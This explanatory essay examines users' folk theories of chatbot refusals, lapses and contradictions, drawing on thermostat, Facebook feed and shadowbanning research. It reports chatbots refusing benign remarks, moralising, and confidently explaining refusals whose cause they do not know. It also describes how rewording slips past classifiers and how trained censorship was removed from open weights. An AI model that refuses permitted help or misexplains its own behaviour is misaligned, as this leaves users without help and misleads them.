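# Folk theories about why AI chatbots refuse, forget and contradict themselves

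## What a folk theory is, and what lies between a question and a chatbot's answer

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are products built around a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Between the user's question and the chatbot's answer, the provider (the company that runs the chatbot) adds standing instructions, notes from earlier conversations, safety checks, and software that decides which of several models will reply. Little of this appears on the screen, so users who wonder why a chatbot refused or forgot a request have to work out their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. People act on these theories, though only some have proved right and others are wrong.

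Suppose a nursery-school teacher is writing a leaflet for parents about poisonous garden plants. She begins by telling a chatbot to keep every answer under a hundred words. Thirty messages later, she asks how the poison in foxgloves acts on the heart, and the chatbot declines to answer. She rewords the question and gets a six-hundred-word reply. She then asks whether cherry laurel belongs in the leaflet, and the chatbot says yes, because the leaves are toxic. The next morning, in the same conversation, she asks again, and the chatbot says laurel is harmless.

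She could blame the chatbot for getting nervous about poisons and then losing attention, as a tired colleague might. She could blame the company for putting a censor in front of the model and, after the refusal, moving her to a cheaper model without telling her. Or she could blame herself for typing "poison" and then confusing the machine by rephrasing. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people respond to manipulative chatbot behaviour, users also blamed the model, its designers or themselves. Some described the model as if it had a mind while knowing that it works by statistics. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* attributes that habit to the form of the product, since people question a chatbot in ordinary language and so readily interpret it as they would another person.

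Each of the teacher's explanations could be partly correct, and nothing on her screen tells her which part.

### What counts as a folk theory

A folk theory is a person's informal explanation of how a system works, which they use to interpret it and decide what to do. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) wrote that such explanations are "folk" because a group shares them and its members learn them from daily life or from each other. They are "theory" because they use abstractions that apply to similar situations, produce predictions and guide behaviour.

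Later writers have kept the central idea but disagree about what counts as a folk theory. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *The Algorithm and the User*, list four definitions, one each from anthropology and cognitive science and two from research on how people use computers. All four concern informal knowledge. One requires a causal explanation, while another requires only a way of understanding that does not come directly from science teaching. A third restricts the term to non-professionals. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects that restriction, arguing that "folk" describes the manner of explaining and that a researcher can hold a folk theory alongside a technical account. Lin's usage seems better for chatbots, because an engineer who does not work for the provider sees the same screen as everyone else.

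The word "theory" may suggest more order than these beliefs have. Kempton conceded this in a footnote replying to the researcher Andrea diSessa, who held that such beliefs are loose collections of separate intuitions. People's beliefs about chatbots range widely. In focus groups with laypeople, Li, Kim and Lou (2026, *Into the black box*) found theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like, and what to expect of it.

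The most closely related concept is the mental model, a term that Kempton lists among other researchers' names for related ideas. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. A mental model represents how a system behaves, for the purposes of some task, and it is good if it lets someone predict what the system would do with a different input. It need not describe the system's inner workings. People can manage their refrigerators, for example, without knowing the cooling cycle. A folk theory is looser and covers more, including the builders' aims. "It forgets things in long chats" could be either, but "They make it forget so that I'll pay for the upgrade" is only a folk theory, because it includes a motive.

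A folk theory is more than a simple factual error. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025. Asked what an AI does when it answers a question, 45% chose looking up the exact answer in a database and 21% chose following a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the correct option, guessing the next words from learned patterns, and regular users did no better, at 27%. A wrong survey answer may be a passing guess. The error becomes a folk theory when someone reasons with it, for example by trusting an answer because it "came from the records", or by taking a contradiction to mean that the records conflict.

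A folk theory may contain no errors. In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a forum thread for users of the code editor Cursor, someone suspected that a weaker model was answering some of their requests without any notice. The reply confirmed that this could happen.

Metaphors can become folk theories. People have called language models "autocomplete", "stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web", and as Lin points out, several of these phrases began as analogies with a limited purpose. They become folk theories when people use them beyond that purpose, as general accounts of what a model is or could become, and draw conclusions from them. Calling a chatbot a parrot can be just a joke, but it becomes a theory when someone concludes from it that the chatbot cannot solve a problem nobody has solved before, which was false by 2026.

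A conspiracy belief is a belief, unsupported by the evidence, that a group is secretly acting together to harm or deceive people. Suspecting a provider of secretly altering answers is not in itself a conspiracy belief, since providers sometimes do this. But both kinds of suspicion can arise when rules are hidden. In a commentary on social media, Tech Policy Press argued that when people cannot see the rules, they can no longer tell a rule meant to keep them watching from one meant to suppress speech.

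### The thermostat as a valve

Kempton studied home heating, which remains the clearest case of a wrong theory that works. His interviews in Michigan turned up two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace, which runs at one constant speed, on and off to keep the room near the setting. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. When he felt cold, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of warm air fast, then turn it down again.

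Engineers side with the feedback theory, but the valve theory is common. Two of the 12 people in Kempton's most detailed interviews held all of it, and at least three more held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned all the way up. Kempton made a rough estimate from these results and one small student survey that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the theory, but the data were thin.

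The evidence that the theories drive behaviour is even thinner. Kempton had hourly thermostat records from 26 houses in New Jersey and showed two of them. In one, the setting changed at bedtime, at meals and when people came or went. In the other, somebody changed it at least hourly whenever the household was awake, as a person balancing heat by hand would. But Kempton had no interviews from those houses, and acknowledged that a family quarrel over the temperature would produce the same pattern. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* later followed the heating controls of 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of households hardly touched them, which left little behaviour for any theory to guide.

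When people act on the valve theory, they often make good decisions. They turn up the heat in colder weather, which is right in many houses because draughts and uneven heating chill the outlying rooms. When they come in from the cold, they set the dial higher than the temperature they want, and this makes them comfortable sooner because cold clothes, walls and furniture take time to catch up with the air. They also correctly expect a lower setting to burn less fuel. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, had concluded that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, since the furnace would have to make up the difference in the morning. He understood the thermostat better than valve theorists do, but he was wrong about the fuel. However, valve theorists adjust the dial more than they need to, and waste fuel when they forget to turn it back.

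A theory survives, then, if its predictions are right when its holder acts on them. Suppose the teacher believes in a list of forbidden words. If she rewords her question and gets an answer, her theory has passed a test, even though there may be no such list. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also recommends editing the message and retrying. Like Bill, she would have little reason to change her mind. During his interview, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace came on by itself at night, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it.

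The comparison with a thermostat is limited because a chatbot product has many mechanisms, and the provider can change them overnight. A thermostat has one dial and one mechanism, which anyone can inspect by opening the case. Kempton noted that people choose the feedback theory unprompted when they can see the system operate.

### One message, step by step

Providers build their products differently and some leave layers out, but the teacher's foxglove question would go through roughly the steps below. A hidden intervention is anything the provider adds along the way that she cannot see.

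The system prompt comes before her words. It contains instructions from the provider that the product normally does not show, and it can set tone, length and forbidden topics. Anthropic publishes the core of Claude's system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison found that the published text leaves out other blocks, which the product adds depending on the features in use. These cover memory, web search, file creation and rules for ending a conversation. He compiled this list by asking Claude, which is weaker evidence than a document from the company.

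The next layer is saved memory, which consists of notes or past chats that the product stores outside the model and feeds back into later conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two switches for ChatGPT. One covers details the user has explicitly asked it to remember, and the other lets it draw on past chats, though it does not retain every detail of them. Saved memory is among the more visible layers, since users can review what ChatGPT remembers and turn the feature off. Turning it off does not delete old chats, and OpenAI still makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

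The product then joins everything into a single text: system prompt, memories, the conversation so far, any files or search results, and the new question. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a conversation outgrows the window, some of the text has to be left out. The transcript doesn't show the user that this has happened, and it may still display an instruction that the model no longer receives. The teacher's thirty-message conversation about plants comes nowhere near the limit for Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts at up to 1 million tokens. Unless her product allows far less, her hundred-word rule was still in the window and the model failed to follow it.

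A classifier is a separate automated check that flags requests or answers and can block them. An input classifier checks the request. Anthropic describes its own classifiers as smaller AI systems. They run on every request to Claude Fable 5 and scan everything the model receives, including memory, files and web results, so text that the user never typed can trigger one. Toxicology is one of the subjects they screen for. Anthropic calls these safeguards intentionally broad and acknowledges that they stop some legitimate requests. Users see no sign of a classifier while it lets messages through.

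If it does flag the foxglove question, software called the router decides which model answers. In Claude's own apps, the usual result is a fallback, in which the product re-runs the flagged request on a less capable model, shows a notice, and labels the reply with that model's name. The conversation then stays with the second model until the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the product blocks some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, without re-running them on a second model.

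How much of this the user sees depends on the application she is using and the provider's policy. In Cursor, according to the forum reply, a request that has fallen back still shows as Fable 5, and the switch is visible only in the usage or billing records. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deliberately weakening certain answers without telling the user, on an estimated 0.03% of traffic, so a user who suspected this at the time could have been right. Anthropic soon apologised for the invisible guardrails, and WinBuzzer (2026) reported that requests Anthropic suspected of distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers, would from then on fall back visibly.

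The language model itself runs only at this stage, taking the assembled text and computing a probability for each possible next token. If training has made a refusal likely at this point, the model writes one in its own words, which is called a trained refusal. The model may also write that it does not know. This is an abstention, which means declining for lack of knowledge rather than because of a rule. The user sees courteous prose in the same voice in both cases, and also when the system prompt led the model to decline.

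Sampling produces a reply by choosing each next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Settings can raise or lower the chance of choosing less probable tokens. The teacher sees only one of the replies her question could have produced, and if she asks again, she sees another.

The last layer is an output filter, which checks the reply itself. Anthropic's safeguards can stop a response midstream. Lin describes how filters in the official app of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive subjects. This layer is hard to miss when it acts because the text stops or is replaced.

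### Lin's four distinctions

Lin argues that most confusion about these products comes from running together things that belong apart, and offers four distinctions to separate them.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token over a vast body of text, and it ends before anyone chats with the model. The deployed system the teacher uses is that model after further training, inside all the layers described above. Those layers can greatly affect the answers. Lin cites GeneGPT, a model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

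The distribution a model has learned also differs from the sample a user receives. A model may give "toxic" a high probability in the sentence about laurel leaves and still occasionally write "harmless". The teacher cannot tell from a single reply whether the model gives that answer usually or only rarely.

A chatbot can draw on three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what is encoded in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a lossy compression of the training text and stays fixed while people chat. Contextual memory is what is currently in the context window. External memory is what the product stores elsewhere, such as logs, profiles and saved notes. A user who says the chatbot "learned" her name last week is usually attributing to the weights something the product retrieved from its notes.

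Lin's remaining distinction, between competence and agency, applies to the explanation that the chatbot got nervous. A system can perform a task well without wishes or fears about it, and Lin would reserve words like "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. The paper is less settled here than elsewhere, since it states that current models lack unified beliefs and intentions but ends by saying that its framework does not determine whether they have agency. The practical advice to ask which tasks the system does reliably, and not to infer a motive from its tone, still holds.

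### Why a trained refusal is not a removable filter

Many users picture a neutral, all-knowing model with a layer of censorship on top, and think the right phrase or a braver company could remove that layer. This picture is fair for classifiers and output filters, which are separate software that a provider can remove without changing the model.

Trained refusals arise differently, through further training after pretraining. Developers first train the model on curated examples of instructions with good responses, then with reward signals derived from people's preferences between answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the whole model has different tendencies afterwards, including refusing, and does not contain an unchanged copy of the pretrained model. Lin adds that the pretrained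 model was not neutral either, because its training text already had its own norms and omissions.

DeepSeek-R1 shows both arrangements in one product. The app's filters run on the company's servers, while the model's weights are public, so anyone who downloads the model gets the censorship in the weights but not the filters. Independent groups have since reduced that censorship, some by training the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions and others by finding and removing the parameters most associated with censorship. They report that the model's other abilities largely survived. The popular picture is therefore partly right, because people can remove a trained refusal. But doing so means altering the model, which requires the weights, and users of ChatGPT or Claude do not have them.

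Those users cannot easily tell from outside which kind of refusal they have met. The obvious test is to reword the question, and *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) did this in an exploratory study of a single case. Refusals persisted when the question was paraphrased or referred to indirectly, which is evidence against a keyword filter but not against a modern classifier, since a classifier also processes language and may well recognise the paraphrase. Lin concludes that the boundary between the two kinds of refusal cannot be observed in models with private weights.

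The same difficulty extends to everything else that the teacher noticed, as the table sets out.

| What the user notices | Layers that could have caused it |
|---|---|
| A refusal | System prompt; input classifier; trained refusal; abstention; output filter |
| A refusal that disappears on a second try | New wording that passes the classifier or shifts the model's probabilities; fallback to another model; sampling |
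| An earlier instruction stops working | Context window; a conflicting system prompt; router or fallback; the model's own lapse; sampling |
| Two answers that contradict each other | Sampling; router or fallback; different memories or search results in the context; a changed system prompt |
| A reply that breaks off or vanishes | Output filter; a limit on the length of replies |
| A sudden drop in quality or change of style | Router or fallback; a hidden limit on the model; saved memory; sampling |

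## How people form theories of systems they cannot see

Several explanations fit each thing the teacher's chatbot did, and little on her screen helps her choose between them. Facebook users were in a similar position a decade earlier, and much of the research on folk theories of software began with them. Facebook's News Feed is the stream of posts a user sees after logging in. An algorithm selects these posts from everything the user's friends have posted and leaves out the rest without notice.

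### The friends who seemed to stop posting

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They used quotas to make the group roughly resemble the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and income. They asked each person whether a public story posted by a hypothetical friend, Sarah, would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 believed it would. These people did not know that Facebook hid any stories, though all but one of the 40 used the site every day.

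They still had explanations for missing posts. Some thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Others had decided that a silent friend never posted, had left Facebook, or did not feel close enough to share things with them. The researchers then opened FeedVis, a program they had built to show, side by side, everything a person's friends had recently posted and the posts Facebook had displayed. One woman found posts from a friend she thought had never posted anything. She had always taken the silence to mean that they were not close. When the researchers wrote to her months later, she had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to.

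People can form theories about the effects of a hidden mechanism without knowing it exists. They blame whoever they can see, which on Facebook meant their friends or themselves.

Of the 15 people who knew about the filter, 12 had worked it out by comparison. They noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and a few had visited friends' pages and found posts that their own feed lacked. Seven had reasoned that, with so many posts, something must be sorting them. Only three had learned of it from the news or from other people. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference, but activity did. All 15 posted and had adjusted at least one feed setting. They included all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group, and Facebook shows such managers how many people each post reaches. Eslami and colleagues conclude that just seeing a filter's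 output does not reveal the filter. Whether activity leads to awareness is less certain, since people who already suspect a filter have more reason to look for its settings.

Of the 30 participants who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 21 said they now tried to influence what they saw, for instance by changing how the feed was sorted or thinking before they clicked "like". Most were at least as satisfied with the feed as before.

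The 62.5% figure describes 40 people at one time, so it doesn't show how aware people are today. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) cites later work in which people knew more about algorithms, and an earlier argument that researchers underestimate awareness when they overlook vague understandings.

### Ten theories, two of them useful

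A second paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), lists ten theories that participants voiced as they explored FeedVis. The Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* quotes a participant on each. Two theories were about the user's own actions: that Facebook shows more from friends you interact with, and less of the kinds of post you have hidden. Three were that Facebook shows a post to more people if it is popular, original or in the right format. Another three were that it favours posts from friends who are newly added, similar to the user or prolific. The ninth was that Facebook chooses posts at random. The researchers named the tenth the Eye of Providence because its holders thought of Facebook as all-seeing and unknowable.

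When the researchers asked people how they would change their feeds, their answers drew only on the two theories about the user's own actions. Eight of the 40 could not think of any method. One woman who wanted to see her cousin's posts said she would gladly do whatever Facebook required if it told her what that was. Kempton's thermostat users kept the valve theory because it gave them a method that worked, whereas someone who believes the feed is random or unknowable has nothing to try.

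People who act on a folk theory can still do the wrong thing. Eslami and colleagues cite teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook favoured commercial words, and users who blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers posted too many baby pictures. The pictures appeared so often because other people liked them, not because the mothers posted an unusual number.

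### Theories that have to keep up with a changing platform

People build these theories from several kinds of evidence. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about who would see their posts. The participants drew on what happened on the platform and on outside sources, and most of their theories combined more than one source. Some theories were much easier to change than others.

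Folk theories often need changing, because platforms alter their algorithms without telling anyone. DeVito's 2021 paper opens with an imagined woman who relies on Facebook both for her city's queer community and for contact with her intolerant family. She decides that Facebook sends posts to people with matching interests, so she fills her queer posts with tags that her family would never care about. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something and the first sign she sees is that the tags no longer protect her.

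To study such revisions, DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks with regular prompts and then interviews. People in this group have more at stake in who sees what, so they probably think harder about it than most. DeVito found that how they adapted to a change depended on how complex their theorizing was and on their relationship with the platform, including what DeVito calls its perceived spirit. A platform's perceived spirit is the user's idea of what it is for, based on the company's statements and actions, the product's features and the values it seems to serve.

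DeVito counted a change whenever users perceived one, whether or not the platform had altered anything, because people adapt to what they believe has happened. This matters more for chatbots because their answers vary from one run to the next, so a user can easily mistake random variation for a change to the system.

People's theories about how a platform works and their opinions of its character, or "spirit", can also reinforce each other. *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit* (Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 24 people from marginalized groups who had lost posts or accounts in the past year and disagreed with the reasons. Typically, a removal that seemed to target someone's identity gave them a low opinion of the platform. That opinion shaped their theory of how moderation worked, and the theory then confirmed the opinion. Because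 only people with a grievance were recruited, the study cannot show how often this happens. But it does show how people can come to explain each new incident by what they believe about a company's character, before anyone has looked into it.

### Shadowbanning and the denials

Shadowbanning means hiding a person's posts, or showing them to fewer people, without telling that person. *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to 2001, when moderators of the website Something Awful limited the reach of people who joined its forums to harass others. Secrecy was useful there because a harasser who does not know about the restriction has no reason to open a new account. A shadowbanned person who earns a living from posts sees their views fall suddenly and has no way to find out why.

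*Shadowbanning* (2024), from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes research in which people who suspected a shadowban tested one another's suspicions and reported what they found. The researchers call this collaborative algorithm investigation. It is possible because posts have an audience, so a person whose post seems to have vanished can ask a friend to look for it.

Instagram, X, TikTok and Facebook all denied shadowbanning or distanced themselves from it. Instagram has been the least consistent. It apologised to pole dancers and admitted suppressing some of their hashtags and content, but its chief executive later said that shadowbanning was "not a thing". The company then admitted that it limited the visibility of certain content. In December 2022 it began letting users check whether their posts or profiles were ineligible for recommendation, and appeal if they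 were. Kojah and colleagues regard this as largely a change of name, from the users' word "shadowban" to Instagram's "non-recommendable". They also cite a legal analysis which argues that the European Union's Digital Services Act effectively bans shadowbanning, with few exceptions, because it requires platforms to notify users.

The researcher Kelley Cotter calls the effect of such denials "black box gaslighting". Only the company can see how its system works, so its word carries more weight than a user's observations. When it denies restricting anyone, a creator whose view counts have collapsed is left to conclude that her posts were dull. If the company was in fact restricting her, it has led her to give up a correct belief.

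Instagram's later admissions support Cotter on the general point, because users had been right that the restrictions existed. They don't show whether any particular creator was restricted, since posts also lose viewers for ordinary reasons and creators hear the same denial whether or not their suspicions are correct. The eight creators in Kojah and colleagues' study, who kept diaries and gave interviews, did a good deal of unpaid work to avoid shadowbans. The researchers class part of that work as misdirected, and none of it made the creators' incomes secure.

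### Theories about chatbots

People build theories about chatbots in much the same way. In their focus groups, Li and colleagues found that people did this by interpreting terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using the chatbot, and comparing it with familiar objects. Each of these methods can mislead. For example, people who hear the term "machine learning" may wrongly assume that the chatbot learns from each conversation as it happens. Li and colleagues also found that these theories shaped how people used chatbots.

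Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023 as part of an early study, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024). They asked the users to draw what happens between a question and an answer, and sorted the explanations into three models.

Four people treated the process as magic, in which a message went in and an answer came out. Eight saw ChatGPT as a super searcher that picked out keywords, looked them up on the internet or in a database and combined the results. One of the eight thought humans helped produce the answers. Six people, all with technical backgrounds, held the remaining theory, the stochastic parrot, in which a single trained model generates the reply word by word with an element of chance.

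These models partly reflect an earlier period. The super-searcher account was a poor description of how ChatGPT wrote its answers in 2023, but it fits some replies quite well now that many chatbots can search the web. Mishra's survey suggests that the belief in a database has also lasted.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants what they thought happened to their messages. Eight thought that ChatGPT used them only to judge whether its answers were good. This made it hard for them to see how a personal detail could reappear in a stranger's conversation, which can happen if a model memorises text from its training. Ten thought their messages could become training data. One of these ten noticed that ChatGPT's answers improved during a conversation and concluded that it was training a personal version of the model for her. But answers can improve within a conversation simply because the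 model takes the earlier messages into account.

By 2025 chatbots could also pass requests to other services. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how people understood this arrangement. They asked 21 Americans to book a New York hotel, once with Google's Gemini and once with ChatGPT, and to draw where their information went. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used a plugin, or add-on, from the travel company Expedia. The drawings fell into four types that differed in the role they gave the chatbot.

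| Model | Where the user's information goes | Held for Gemini | Held for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | To the chatbot, which does most of the work and passes information to its parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | Through the chatbot to the parent company, which deals with the hotel service | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | To the chatbot and its parent company, which are one and the same | 4 | 0 |
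| Agent | From the chatbot straight to the hotel service, with no parent company involved | 9 | 21 |

No one considered OpenAI when thinking about ChatGPT, and people trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini. With Gemini, many drew on their existing views of Google. One man refused to give it payment details because of Google's privacy record, while a woman was comfortable doing so because she knew the company. The comparison is confounded because Google was already a familiar place to look for hotels and ChatGPT could not complete a booking at the time.

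Wang and colleagues asked about data, not about refusals or lapses. But hidden interventions come from the provider, and the agent model leaves the provider out, so people who hold it can blame only the chatbot or themselves for a refusal or lapse. Similarly, Facebook users who didn't know about the filter blamed their friends.

### What chatbot users cannot compare

Several findings about feeds should hold for chatbots. Users of both see a result but not the process behind it, which the company can change at any time. Providers of both have sometimes restricted people without notice, as Anthropic did when it weakened some of Fable 5's answers. People judge both products partly by what they think the company wants.

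Chatbot users have very different evidence, though. Most of the Facebook users who discovered the filter did so by comparing friends with one another, and shadowbanned users could ask someone else to look for a post. FeedVis could display the hidden posts because they still existed on the friends' own pages. A chatbot conversation is private, and there is usually no complete version to compare it with. When a model writes a trained refusal, no uncensored answer exists elsewhere. Only the provider has the access needed to build a partial FeedVis for classifiers, which would show what the model would have written if the check had not stopped it.

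Users swap screenshots on forums, but two people who type the same question may have different saved memories, different system prompts or even different models behind the same name. Their results can also differ by chance. If a chatbot refuses a certain question 30% of the time because of random sampling, and two friends each ask it once, one will get an answer and the other a refusal 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). They could easily conclude that the provider treats them differently. If the chatbot really did refuse one of them 60% of the time and the other 30%, each would need to ask about 40 times in separate conversations to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and hardly anyone will do that.

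Users can also ask a chatbot to explain itself, whereas nobody could ask the Facebook feed why it had left out a cousin's post. A chatbot will readily explain its own refusal, whether or not it has any information about the cause, so relying on its explanation can be worse than having no explanation.

### What interviews, posts and logs can show

People's theories of a system are also hidden from researchers, and each method of studying those theories captures something slightly different.

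An interview can prompt people to invent an explanation on the spot, as Bill did with Kempton. After describing how ChatGPT produced an answer, one of Zhang and colleagues' participants added, "I just use it. I mean, I never thought about that before." Her drawing shows what she could come up with when asked, which may have little to do with how she ordinarily uses ChatGPT. The ten theories of the Facebook feed have a similar weakness, because people formed and revised them while looking at FeedVis, which showed them far more than Facebook did.

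Some researchers design their studies to limit the problem. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues wrote the factors each person had mentioned on cards and asked the person to arrange them to show how the platform worked. They then gave the person cards with factors he or she had not mentioned and asked for a second arrangement. This kept the first arrangement separate from anything the researchers had suggested.

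In Wang and colleagues' pilot sessions, participants kept getting inconsistent replies from the chatbot, and some bookings failed. The researchers therefore supplied fixed prompts and showed everyone a screenshot of a successful booking. This was sensible for a study of where people think their data goes, but it removed the inconsistency that users normally have to explain.

Forum posts are free of an interviewer's influence and contain theories that people care enough about to argue for. *Discursively negotiating AI*, which used text-mining software on posts from online communities, found four shared pictures of a chatbot, including a "creative partner" and a "technology of power". But people who post may be unusual. In Eslami and colleagues' study, everyone who only read Facebook and didn't post was unaware of the filter. If chatbot forums are similar, they will make theories look more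 common and more elaborate than they are among people who never post.

Chat logs record what people do, at a scale interviewers can't match, but not why they do it. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) make this objection to log studies in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, and their interviews with 36 graduate students show how badly a log can mislead. One student called the chatbot a mathematical framework that produces words from probabilities, but still thanks it and says "please" because it sometimes feels like talking to a person, knowing that this may do nothing for the answer. A researcher who saw only the log might reasonably conclude that the student believed the machine had feelings. Twenty of the 36 students switched between treating the chatbot as a tool and treating it as something like a person.

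A prompt that fits a false belief does not prove that its author holds it. Someone who types "search your database" may believe the chatbot has one, may have copied the phrase from a friend, or may have found that it works. Even simple factual statements in a log can be false. One woman in Zhang and colleagues' study gave ChatGPT a made-up weight when she asked for diet advice, and a researcher reading the log would have counted it as a personal disclosure. Zhang and colleagues also analysed 200 logged conversations, but they used them to see what kinds of information people typed and relied on interviews to learn what people believed.

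None of these methods shows how common a theory is. Finding eight super searchers among 19 interviewees shows little more than that the theory exists. Measuring how common it is requires a survey, and French and Hancock (2017) ran one without asking people to describe a mechanism they might never have considered. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, they collected metaphors for the Facebook feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, used factor analysis in a second survey of 1,547 to find which metaphors went together, and repeated the analysis with another 1,597. The resulting groups reflect people's attitudes to a platform more than their beliefs about how it works. To learn whether people turn to a particular theory when a chatbot refuses them, a researcher would still have to ask them about the refusal, preferably soon after it happened.

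## Theories of why a chatbot refuses

For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about refusals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One man had mentioned to a chatbot, while discussing how alcohol affects people as they age, that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He decided it was no longer on his side and began to worry about what would happen to the things he had told it.

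A more ordinary explanation is that his remark resembled a medical question. Training may have made the model likely to decline such questions, or the provider may have told it to in the system prompt, and he would have seen much the same reply in either case.

### Six causes and their wording

A reply like that one can come from a trained refusal, a classifier, a rule in the system prompt or an abstention. It can also come from a missing ability, as when a user asks the product to open a link and it can't. The remaining cause is a copyright filter, which stops the model from reproducing long stretches of protected text.

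| Kind of refusal | Cause | Typical wording | Theory it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Training made declining the likely reply | "I can't help with that", often with a moral reason | Moralising, censorship |
| Classifier block | A separate check flagged the request or the reply | "we've limited access to this content for safety reasons" | Censorship, surveillance, personal punishment |
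| System-prompt rule | The provider's instructions exclude the subject | "I can only help with questions about your order" | A company protecting itself |
| Copyright filter | A check found a match with protected text | "I can't reproduce this text for copyright reasons" | Legal caution |
| Missing ability | The product lacks the tool, file or access | "I can't open that link" | Laziness |
| Abstention | The model lacks the knowledge to answer | "I'm unable to answer that question" | Evasion, censorship |

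The wordings for the system-prompt rule, the copyright filter and the missing ability are invented examples, and the last column lists the theories each wording most readily suggests. Tang and colleagues' interviewees voiced several of these theories, including surveillance and corporate carelessness. Laziness is a guess at how people interpret a chatbot that says it can't do something.

The form of a refusal sometimes helps identify its cause. The notice in the classifier row is an error message that GPT-5 returned when Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked it to repeat certain Wikipedia pages for *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. An error instead of a reply suggests a check outside the model. But the form can vary within one product. DeepSeek sometimes declined English requests with an apology in prose, while its refusals of Chinese requests were error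 codes. Dai and colleagues saw these codes because they used the programmers' interface, and a consumer app may show a friendlier message instead.

### The moral reason

The wording of refusals supports users who complain that chatbots moralise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. They used another model to sort the replies, after checking its sorting against human judgements on 100 examples. In 77% of cases the model declined in its own words. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% said the model was unable to comply. In another 2% of cases, an error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request.

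The reason given for a refusal depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. People who use different models could therefore form opposite impressions of chatbots in general, with some finding them preachy and others curt. Apologies have also become less common, falling from more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 to 4% or fewer for those released by early 2026.

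Every request in the study was harmful, so the results don't show how often chatbots lecture people who ask innocent questions. The results also cover only the reasons chatbots give for refusing, not what causes the refusals. When a chatbot writes that a request would be harmful, the user sees a judgement on the request, and perhaps on himself, but not the provider's choice of which requests to train the model to decline. People who blame the chatbot's morals may be describing the same refusal as people who blame the company's policy.

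### Shame and the corporate voice

Some of Tang and colleagues' interviewees felt that refusals were judgments of them. One woman felt shame the first time a chatbot told her it couldn't talk about something. Another, who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide, was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when it told her it couldn't break curses for her. She found this insulting and blamed "Western normative frameworks". She also thought that blunt refusals came from somewhere other than the main system, because the voice changed and sounded corporate.

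Her inference from the voice is reasonable but unreliable. Providers do run separate checks, and a fixed notice from one of them would sound unlike the model. But training can also give a model a stock phrase for declining, which will sound just as out of place in a warm conversation.

People had these reactions even when they knew they were dealing with a machine. One man felt betrayed when a chatbot wouldn't help him during an online quarrel, "even though I know it was just the machine with safety protocols". A mental health professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

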